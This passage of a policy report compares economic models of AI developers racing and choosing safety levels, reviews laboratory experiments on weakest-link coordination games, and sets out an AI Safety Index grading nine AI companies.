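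Brooks objects that even Anarchia is not a true weakest-link case. If two owners split a square island down the middle, each has a coast as long as two sides of the island. A nervous owner can add a third length of dyke along the boundary between the halves and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. This is wasteful, because the pair build five lengths of dyke when four would protect the whole island. Some AI risks allow a similar defence. A hospital or a bank can harden its own systems against attacks from any lab's model. It is difficult to see an equivalent defence against a pandemic, or against an AI system that nobody controls.

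All these models count only the contributors' own losses. When Varian finds that equal labs reach the right level of safety under weakest link, he means the level that is best for the labs. Suppose that two labs with unit costs of 0.25 value success at 1 each, and that the rest of the world values it at 8. The labs still stop at 75% reliability, but the best level for everyone is 95%. Making the labs more alike does nothing to close that gap, and even identical labs can be far too careless if they all underestimate the harm to outsiders.

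Safety also has several dimensions. For example, one lab might score 3 on safeguards against misuse and 1 on protection against theft, while another has the reverse scores. Both average 2, so ranking them by average would show no difference. But an attacker could still exploit the second lab's weak safeguards, and a thief could target the first lab's weak security. If each lab copied the other's better practice, both would score 3 on both measures without inventing anything new.

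## Models of developers racing each other

In the public-good models, a lab that takes more care spends more money. In a race, it can also fall behind its rivals, and that risk depends on how close they are. The same lab might test a model for six months when its nearest rival is two years behind, but for six weeks when the rival is level. Race models treat care as a response to competitors. Carelessness at one lab can make the others less careful, and some of the differences in care between labs may simply reflect their positions in the race.

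### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the probability of disaster, so this is a leading-developer rule in which the race determines who leads.

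A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win with safety s, it can expect (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to win with a safety level below that. The leader can be as careful as it likes, provided its score still matches the best one the laggard would be willing to reach. This gives

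s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 50% and the laggard would go no lower than 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 25%.

So the more capable team is also the more careful one, because its lead gives it room to be careful. This is the opposite of the earlier worry that careless labs would tend to be ahead. It also means a leading lab's good safety record may be weak evidence of how it would behave if a rival caught up.

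The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that capabilities can differ by up to twice what a developer gives up by taking full precautions.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
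| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams cut more corners to get ahead when they know they are nearly level than when they don't know where they stand.

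Competitors can lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every competitor pledges to give away part of any enormous profits. If the labs pledge half, to causes that each lab values 80% as much as keeping the money, an enmity of 0.6 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.33 without the pledge. A leader 0.3 ahead then raises its safety level from 50% to 90%.

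### Giving the labs different habits

The teams in this model differ in capability but have the same attitude to disaster. Fixing one lab's behaviour and letting the other respond can show the effect of a difference in attitude. In the table, lab A is 0.3 more capable than lab B, and enmity is 0.6.

| Lab A | Lab B | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to B | Responds to A | A | 50% |
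| Responds to B | Never takes precautions | A | 70% |
| Responds to B | Always takes full precautions | A | 0% |
| Never takes precautions | Responds to A | A | 100% |
| Always takes full precautions | Responds to A | B | 30% |

A careless lab that is behind adds 20 percentage points of risk even though it never wins, because the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. In the last row, lab A commits to full precautions and loses the race, but the risk still falls from 50% to 30% because B can win without cutting its own precautions much. The commitment lowers A's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.28.

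Another way to isolate the effect of spread is to fix the two labs' safety levels so that they average 50%. If both are at 50%, lab A wins and the risk is 50%. If A is at 60% and B at 40%, A still wins and the risk falls to 40%. At 70% and 30%, B overtakes A and the risk rises to 70%. Spread therefore lowers the risk when the more capable lab is also the more careful one and the difference in care is smaller than its lead. If the more capable lab is the less careful one, spread always raises the risk.

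### Luck, and tests by the losers

The jump from 40% to 70% occurs because the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a lead raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Two states still choose safety levels once. A parameter called decisiveness controls how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A net lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance at a decisiveness of 5 and a 55% chance at a decisiveness of 1. At a decisiveness of 5, the 60% and 40% labs above carry a risk of about 48%, only two points lower than two labs at 50%.

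Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners gains a developer little. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. In a less decisive race, public knowledge helps, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed Soviet boasts and built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

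In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that a model with luck, unlike the original model, explains why top AI labs invest in safety even though they know a lot about each other's capabilities. This behavior fits a race with a moderately uncertain path, but it would also fit one in which customers or governments demand some safety.

The paper then lets the loser cause a disaster as well, for instance by testing an early version of the technology. Overall safety becomes a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. In the version where neither state knows its capability, if the winner and the loser count equally and enmity is 0.9, each state's safety level falls to 55% of what it would have been. This is free riding again, because each state now gets less of the benefit of its own care.

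Emery-Xu and colleagues' extension on types of government comes closest to the question of unequal care. In it, some states mind a disaster less than others, and the paper suggests that autocracies may be among them. A democracy racing against an autocracy chooses a lower safety level than it would against another democracy. However, the theorem concerns a change in how much states mind disaster on average. It does not compare states that mind disaster equally with states that mind it unequally but have the same average.

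A large capability gap is also less reassuring when rivals are bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when a laggard will deploy a risky technology. If rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, it holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

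### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how many firms should compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk from AGI rises.

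In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the winning firm when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. As an invented example, suppose AGI carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and the winner earns 15 if there is no catastrophe. The winner's expected payoff is 12 − 20 = −8, while a firm that loses to a rival can expect −20. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if one of them is going to, each would rather be the winner. Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, saying that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

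Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. When there are fewer firms than the cutoff, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can spend on both speed and safety, but when there are more, extra resources make it less safe. A limit on computing power that seems sensible in an industry with many firms could therefore do harm in one with few.

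The results for a single careful firm are more encouraging in this model than in the others. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. But a firm that expects to gain by breaking its commitment will struggle to convince anyone.

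In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) models when firms choose to deploy and reaches a harsher conclusion: the race stops only if firms themselves bear the cost of ruin. Tan derives how much liability that would take. As with Varian's liability rules, the difficulty is that no firm can pay damages greater than its own worth.

### Racing or keeping pace with safety

Labs can change speed as they watch each other, which models with one-off choices leave out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose their development speed, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in institutions' readiness, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms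 face a hazard of disaster that depends on how far above it is. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

A firm earns more as its own capability grows, at a rate α, and less as its rival's grows, at a rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous a race from the threshold would be. If the safety threshold moves at half of racing speed, α is 2 and β is 1, there are three regions:

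| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but never permanent pacing from a level start |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

Pacing means that the two firms advance together at the speed of safety. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms consider the extra growth worth the danger. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival races regardless. It is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not the firm slows down.

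In the middle region, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader with a small advantage slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down would be worthwhile if the rival were going to pace after catching up. The leader's decision therefore depends as much on what it expects the rival to do as on the hazard.

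Even in the pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up with the leader. The model assumes that only the leader's capability creates the hazard, so the follower can earn more by catching up without adding to the danger. A close follower also makes the leader more willing to wait. A fast laggard is therefore harmless until it reaches the frontier, but this result depends on the assumption about the hazard. A follower that could cause its own accident, or release a model without safeguards, would add to the risk earlier.

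The firms in the model differ only in capability, but they could also disagree about the danger. With the cutoffs in the table, two firms that both put the effective hazard at 0.8 could pace. If one put it at 0.4 and the other at 1.2, the average would be the same, but the first would prefer to race and joint pacing would collapse. A smaller disagreement, such as 0.55 and 1.05, might help, because both firms would still prefer joint pacing to a joint race, and the more worried one would slow down even if its rival kept racing. As in Kunreuther and Heal's model, a little variation can move firms out of a bad equilibrium, but a lot of it prevents cooperation.

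Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals can see a model only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag gains a lead before anyone can respond. If safe development moves at half the speed of racing, a six-month lag gives the firm a lead equal to three months of racing. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough and the hazard's ceiling is low enough. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag.

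This result seems to differ from that of Armstrong and colleagues, where more information usually meant more risk, because their teams choose only once. Learning that a rival is close can then only change how hard a team races. When firms can respond to each other over time, visibility lets each one slow down without fear of a hidden rival. Repeated interaction is closer to how labs compete, which favours disclosing internal capabilities, at least where some agreement on pace is possible.

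### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan quantifies the difference between a race and a common limit that binds every developer. In the model, three labs each choose once what share of their compute (chips and data centres) to devote to capability research. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The model adds the labs' hazards together because a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

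The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A racing lab slows down by another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake. Under a common rule the condition is only V ≥ r.

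With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab will delay by a month only if that reduces the hazard by at least 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule. Of those 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

| | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
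|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab at 0.06%, rivals respond | 35% at each rival | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If only one of the three labs restrains itself to the common rule's level, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of compute and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of the one achieved when the rule binds all three labs. Most of it comes directly from the lab's own restraint. If its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk would still fall to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four points.

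When one lab slows down, its rivals may speed up. They have more to lose from a catastrophe, but they may also be in a closer contest, where extra speed gains them more. Gan shows that, for small changes with N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab has at stake without it, and speed up if it is less. This threshold is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so a slight slowdown by one lab is more likely to make the others go faster in a more crowded industry.

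In Gan's figures, risk is also lower when labs move at unequal speeds. With one lab restrained, the three labs put an average of about 23% of their compute into research, and the risk is 57%. If all three put in 25%, the risk would be 66%. This is because hazard rises steeply at low levels of research and then flattens, so even 5% at every lab carries a 40% risk. Stopping one lab almost completely therefore reduces risk more than slowing all three to the same average.

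In Gan's model, labs slow to the common rule's pace if they all publish their capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so the prize no longer rewards speed. Each lab's research also moves every lab's frontier, so each takes all of the added hazard into account. In practice, a delay of a few months restores part of the head start, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what domestic labs publish. The model covers only catastrophe from loss of control, not misuse of what the labs publish.

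The 75% risk at full speed and the 50% racing share are both assumed inputs. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also runs the model with 25%. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points rather than 69, and the racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7%. The contest for the prize explains 44% of the gap rather than 65%, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes of racing. If one lab restrained itself in this case and the others did not react, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18%. The direction of the main result stays the same, but its size depends heavily on the assumed risk. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race.

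Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would increase research from 50% to 75% of compute, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. So a uniform improvement in safety work lowers the risk, but labs offset part of the gain by going faster.

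### Should careful labs be at the frontier?

These models disagree partly because catastrophe works differently in each.

| Model | Who chooses | What they choose | What causes catastrophe | Whose conduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams, once | Safety level | The winner's AI fails | The winner's |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states, once | Safety level | The winner's technology fails, or either state's in the extension | The winner's, or both |
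| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number of firms, once | Resources for speed or safety | AGI goes wrong | The first to reach AGI |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms, continuously | Speed | The frontier is above the safety threshold | The leader's |
| Gan | Any number of labs, once | Compute for research | A failure at any lab | Every lab's |

None of these models was designed to vary care across labs while holding the average fixed. Most start with labs that are identical or differ only in capability. They provide good reasons to think that rivalry makes labs less careful on average, but weaker evidence about whether differences in care between labs matter. The calculations above with unequal habits and beliefs go beyond the results proved in the original papers.

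These models help with a long-running argument about whether people who worry about AI should build it. The case for building it is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, and the world is safer if a careful lab does so first. In the covariance formula, a careful leader makes the covariance between leading and carelessness negative. In the two-lab example, disaster is certain if the reckless lab is the only one. Adding a lab that is 0.3 ahead and responds to its rival lowers the chance of disaster to 70%.

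The objection to a careful developer joining the race is that its entry speeds everyone up. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the case for racing that treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they would otherwise have held back, the careful developer has helped create the danger that was its reason for joining.

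In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a new lab with the same attitudes as the existing ones lowers the risk only if it enters with a larger lead than the current leader has. If the leading lab is 0.3 ahead of the next and enmity is 0.6, the risk is 50%. If the new lab enters 0.1 behind the leader, the leader cuts its safety level to 17% and the risk rises to 83%. If it enters 0.3 ahead of the old leader, the risk stays at 50%. A newcomer that would always take full precautions could enter just behind the leader without raising the risk, because nobody would have to reduce precautions to beat it, but it wouldn't win either.

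The earlier example of a third developer joining two careless ones assumed that the first two did not react. If the extra competition halved their chances of aligning a superintelligence, from 10% to 5%, the newcomer would need a chance of about 29%, rather than 19%, to avoid raising the risk.

A careful lab has a stronger case for staying in front if it already has a large lead. It has room to take precautions, and dropping out could give the lead to a less careful lab. It can also use the lead to wait, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. A lab that gives up all its extra time to stay ahead loses the chance to take those precautions or wait.

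In Gan's model, every lab's hazard counts and one lab's safety findings cannot protect another, so a lab that slows almost to a stop affects the total much as an absent lab would. The strongest support for a careful entrant comes from the public project modeled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but that project works only if rivals believe it will stay cautious. A private lab that hides its most capable models will find it hard to prove that it will stay cautious, so its rivals may respond to it as they would to any other competitor.

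## Laboratory experiments on weakest-link and best-shot groups

The models so far assume that each lab works out its best reply to the others. People often don't, and for almost forty years economists have paid volunteers to play small versions of these games to see what they do. The games show how a group reacts to its least careful member, and whether differences between members make that reaction better or worse. They can't show how dangerous a company's AI model is. Most of the volunteers are students playing for a few euros or dollars, with no board, investors or customers to answer to.

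Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that people free ride least under weakest link and most under best shot. Players' behaviour strongly confirmed the theory under weakest link, best shot and total effort when they moved one after another, but got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal when they moved at the same time. The favourable weakest-link results also came from pairs. Gillet and Van Vugt note that Hirshleifer's prediction also fares well with three players but runs into problems in larger groups, which matters here because there are more than three frontier labs.

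### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people play a weakest-link game for ten rounds. In each round, everyone picks a number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. The payoff table, which Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reprint in a survey of such games, comes down to a simple formula in dollars:

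payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × lowest number in the group − 0.10 × own number

Suppose fourteen people choose 7 and a fifteenth chooses 3. The fourteen earn $0.50 each and the fifteenth earns $0.90. If the fifteenth had also chosen 7, everyone would have earned $1.30. The cautious choice therefore costs the fifteenth person 40 cents and each of the others 80 cents. In the next round, anyone who expects another 3 does best by choosing 3, and anyone who suspects somebody will go lower has a reason to go lower too.

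Although everybody would have preferred 7, the groups quickly fell to 1. Other experimenters have since got the same result with groups as small as six. Pairs who stayed together reached 7, but players who changed partners every round did not.

Group size matters so much because each player has to count on everyone else. If the only choices were 7 and 1, choosing 7 would earn more on average only if there were more than a 50% chance that everyone else would choose it. In a pair, the threshold is 50% confidence in one partner. In a group of fifteen whose members choose independently, it is 95% confidence in each of the other fourteen. With five labs it would be 84%, and with eight it would be 91%. These thresholds depend on the payoffs and would be lower if effort cost less relative to what it protects. Still, a large group can collapse to low effort even when nearly all its members are willing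 to do their part.

Van Huyck and colleagues also removed the cost of effort for some rounds. Groups soon reached the best outcome, but effort collapsed again when the cost returned. A good safety record from a period when precautions required little sacrifice may therefore be weak evidence of what labs will do once they require much more.

### The same average, with a few low contributors

An experiment in Vienna compared weakest link with total effort. Its 580 students played in groups of ten, and each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every member of a group lost €15 if the group missed a threshold, which was at least 15 tokens from each member under weakest link and 150 tokens from the group as a whole under total effort. In other groups the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens per member. The students played once without any contact, then again in new groups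 after exchanging non-binding pledges.

| Average chance of reaching the threshold | Weakest link | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold, no pledges | 30% | 30% |
| Known threshold, pledges | 90% | 60% |
| Uncertain threshold, no pledges | 2% | 37% |
| Uncertain threshold, pledges | 15% | 50% |

Uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution, but under weakest link it led a few students to contribute very little. Even after pledges, 5% contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include at least one such student, and 40% of the groups in the experiment were certain to fail. Under total effort, other members could make up for a low contributor.

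This is good evidence that spread is harmful in weakest-link groups when the average stays the same. Labs also face an uncertain threshold, since nobody knows how much precaution is enough. The total-effort result is less reliable, because uncertainty cut the success rate of total-effort groups from 80% to 7% in an earlier experiment with similar rules, and people in a follow-up contributed only about half of what they had pledged.

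A low contributor can also lead others to contribute less, even when the rules don't require them to match. In a public goods game, Kurzban (2001) found that most players were willing to contribute as much as the lowest contributor or slightly more, apparently because they disliked carrying an unequal share. If people who run labs feel the same way, a careless lab could make the others less careful even where total risk is just the sum of the labs' individual risks.

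Other experiments add an attacker. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, by Kovenock, reports an experiment in which one side defends a network that fails if any part of it falls. When the side that spent more on a part was certain to win it, attackers went after a single random target more than 80% of the time. When spending more only improved the odds, they still did so almost 45% of the time, although theory predicted that they would spread their spending evenly across the parts. A thief who can't tell which lab has the weakest security might also pick one at random. Better security at the second-worst lab would then help more than it would against a thief who knows which lab is weakest.

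### Groups whose members have different costs

The most direct test of variation comes from Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006), in *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*. They put 320 students at the University of Valencia into 80 groups of four, which stayed together for 30 rounds. Each member chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and received

200 − cost × own effort + bonus × lowest effort in the group

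in points worth a fifth of a euro cent each. The average cost was 7 in every group, but its distribution varied. Students earned about €20 for a 90-minute session.

Brandts and colleagues set the bonus at 8 for the first ten rounds so that groups would get stuck at low effort, but those rounds also illustrate how unequal costs do harm in Varian's weakest-link model. With that bonus, a member with a cost of 7 gains from making an effort if everyone else matches it, but a member with a cost of 9 or 13 loses by making an effort whatever the others do. In round 10, the lowest effort was zero in all 61 groups with unequal costs. It was also zero in 16 of the 19 groups with equal costs, so unequal costs ruled out a level of shared effort that groups with equal costs seldom reached.

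In round 11 the bonus rose to 14, and now every member of every group could gain if all of them made full effort.

| Costs of the four members | Average lowest effort, rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| 1, 9, 9, 9 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| 5, 5, 9, 9 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 5, 5, 5, 13 | 12.7 | 17.3 |

Unequal groups did no better than equal ones, although Brandts and colleagues had expected them to, because a member with low costs would be the natural person to go first. Two of the three unequal arrangements did somewhat worse than the equal groups at first, though the evidence is weak when comparing groups' lowest efforts, and by the last ten rounds there was no significant difference. The equal groups also had a slight head start, since three of them hadn't fallen to zero. So once everyone had something to gain from full effort, the spread in costs mattered much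 less than the difficulty of getting four people to raise their effort together. No arrangement averaged much more than half the possible effort.

The number of leaders, meaning members who raised their effort by at least 20 as soon as the bonus went up, mattered more. By round 20, the average lowest effort was 4 in groups with no leader, 8 in groups with one, 11 with two and 24 with three. Members with low costs were slightly less likely to lead than those with high costs (50% against 60%). People led more often when others in the group had the same cost as they did. Brandts and colleagues suggest that this may be because similar people are easier to predict, or because people feel more loyalty to them.

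Costs did affect who followed the first move. To gain on average by raising effort from 0 to 10, a member with a cost of 1 needs a 7% chance that the rest will match it, while a member with a cost of 13 needs a 93% chance. In the groups with costs of 5, 5, 5 and 13, the high-cost member tended to reduce effort just after the bonus rose, and the other three reduced theirs too.

If labs behave like these students, a single careful lab is unlikely to achieve much by setting an example, but two or three similar labs acting together have a better chance. Groups with one unusually willing member also did better than groups with one unusually reluctant member, even though their average costs were the same. With about 20 groups of each kind, this difference could be chance.

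The students knew how costs were distributed in their group, but labs may not know how costly their rivals find safety work. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) shows that when costs are private, a narrower spread of costs can make the best weakest-link equilibrium either better or worse. Under best shot, who contributes may depend on more than members' resources. *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on contributions* found signs that the source of members' wealth might matter in unequal groups, although it had no significant effect in total-effort games.

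### Help from the member with low costs

*Stand by Me*, a later experiment by Brandts, Cooper and colleagues (2016), used the same game in 99 groups of four, where one member had a cost of 1 and the other three had costs of 9. From round 11, the low-cost member in some groups could not only set an example but also lower each of the others' costs by one unit or more, paying for every unit given. For instance, lowering all three from 9 to 8 raised the helper's own cost from 1 to 4.

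| Average payoff in rounds 21–30, in points | Member who could help | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| No help possible | 476 | 288 |
| Help adjustable every round | 377 | 302 |
| Help fixed for ten rounds at a time | 467 | 377 |
| Experimenters set all costs at 7 | 381 | 383 |

Adjustable help cost the helpers a lot and barely benefited anyone else. Helpers gave some help in 70% of rounds, so they weren't simply selfish, but half of them changed the amount at least six times in 20 rounds. They tended to cut it just as the group started to do well. A cut reduced the others' lowest effort by nearly three times as much as an increase raised it. Brandts and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the results and concluded that the helpers were too optimistic about how soon the others had learned to make high effort.

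When helpers had to commit to a fixed amount of help for ten rounds, groups had time to settle. Four groups that had settled at full effort then received less help, and they stayed at full effort apart from a brief dip in two of them. Commitment also improved results in a second experiment, where helpers did part of the others' work themselves.

This favours help that a lab can't easily take back. Other labs can keep using a published test suite whatever the donor later decides. Staff time or a monitoring service is more like the adjustable help, because the donor can withdraw it as soon as things seem to be going well.

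*Stand by Me* also cites a field study in which variation helped. Hamilton and co-authors found that teams in a garment plant were more productive when their members differed more in ability, with average ability held fixed. They suspected that the more able workers had taught the less able ones. If so, the benefit came from contact between workers, and there would be little reason to expect it among AI labs that keep their methods secret.

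### Getting a group out of the trap

Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the later experiments and think the early ones gave too gloomy an impression. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because real groups can usually talk, watch each other and try again. Labs can do all of these to some extent, so comparing them with fifteen strangers who couldn't talk to each other is harsh.

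Higher rewards help, as the larger bonus in Valencia did. Smaller steps and more rounds also help, because players lose less when they test whether others will follow. A brief statement of what a player intends to do can quickly bring a group to the best outcome, even with no penalty for lying. Failure also disappeared when people had to buy their place in the game, perhaps because nobody would pay to enter and then choose 1.

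Talk works less well when a player would benefit from misleading the others. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player game in which both players earn 1,000 if they both take the risky option, and a player who takes it alone earns nothing. In one version, the cautious option always pays 800, so a player who plans to be cautious gains nothing by promising to take the risk. In another, it pays 900 if the other player takes the risk and 700 if not, so a cautious player could gain 200 from a false promise. Experiments support the prediction that messages are less effective in the second version. Labs in a race are closer to that version, because each lab gains ground when its rivals slow down to be careful, whether or not it does the same. Labs should therefore benefit more from promises that outsiders can check than from pledges like those in Vienna.

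Slow growth is another remedy. A small group that has learned to make high effort can keep its effort high as it grows, provided newcomers join gradually and know the group's history. But the experimenter decides when each newcomer joins, whereas a company with enough chips and engineers can start developing frontier models whenever it likes, and several can do so at once.

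## Safety frameworks and evaluation reports compared

The researchers in the Valencia experiments set how much the members of a group differed, but outsiders have to estimate the differences between AI labs, mostly from what the companies choose to publish. Two large grading exercises both find wide gaps in how companies test their models and organise their decisions. The gaps are smaller on keeping control of very capable systems, because every company does badly.

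### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, using company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

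| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
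| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities. "Current harms" includes benchmark results, incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

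The average score is 1.27, a D, and Anthropic scores 2.33 points higher than Mistral, a gap of more than half the scale. Three companies score above 2, five score below 1, and only Meta falls in between. The institute includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection in April. But companies behind the frontier are not the main reason for the wide range, because scores among the five American-owned developers alone run from 2.66 to 0.65.

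Governance grades vary most, from a B to four Fs, but risk assessment grades separate the companies most clearly. The three leaders all document how they test for dangerous capabilities, including on versions of a model that will comply with any request. They also work with outside testers and pay people who report flaws. Meta ranks just below them. The reviewers gave xAI a D- and gave Fs to the other four companies, which provided little to assess.

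No company does well in existential safety. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy", and rated them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute describes the differences between companies on the largest risks as marginal. If no lab knows how to control a much more capable system, bringing the worst lab up to the standard of the best would do little to reduce the risk of loss of control, and it would matter less which lab reached a decisive capability first. Raising the worst lab's standard could still greatly reduce the risk of misuse, since the leaders have safeguards that other companies lack.

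As far as the scores reflect real care, the spread between companies currently lowers risk under the leading-developer rule. The institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies racing hardest toward the frontier, and these four also have the highest scores. If the top three each had a 30% chance of reaching a decisive capability first, and the other six shared the remaining 10% equally, the winner's expected score would be 2.16, compared with a plain average of 1.27.

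That fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lead gives a lab room to be careful. It could also simply be that large, successful companies can afford more people to run tests and write reports. Either way, the pattern might not last if a less careful company caught up.

### No company is best at everything

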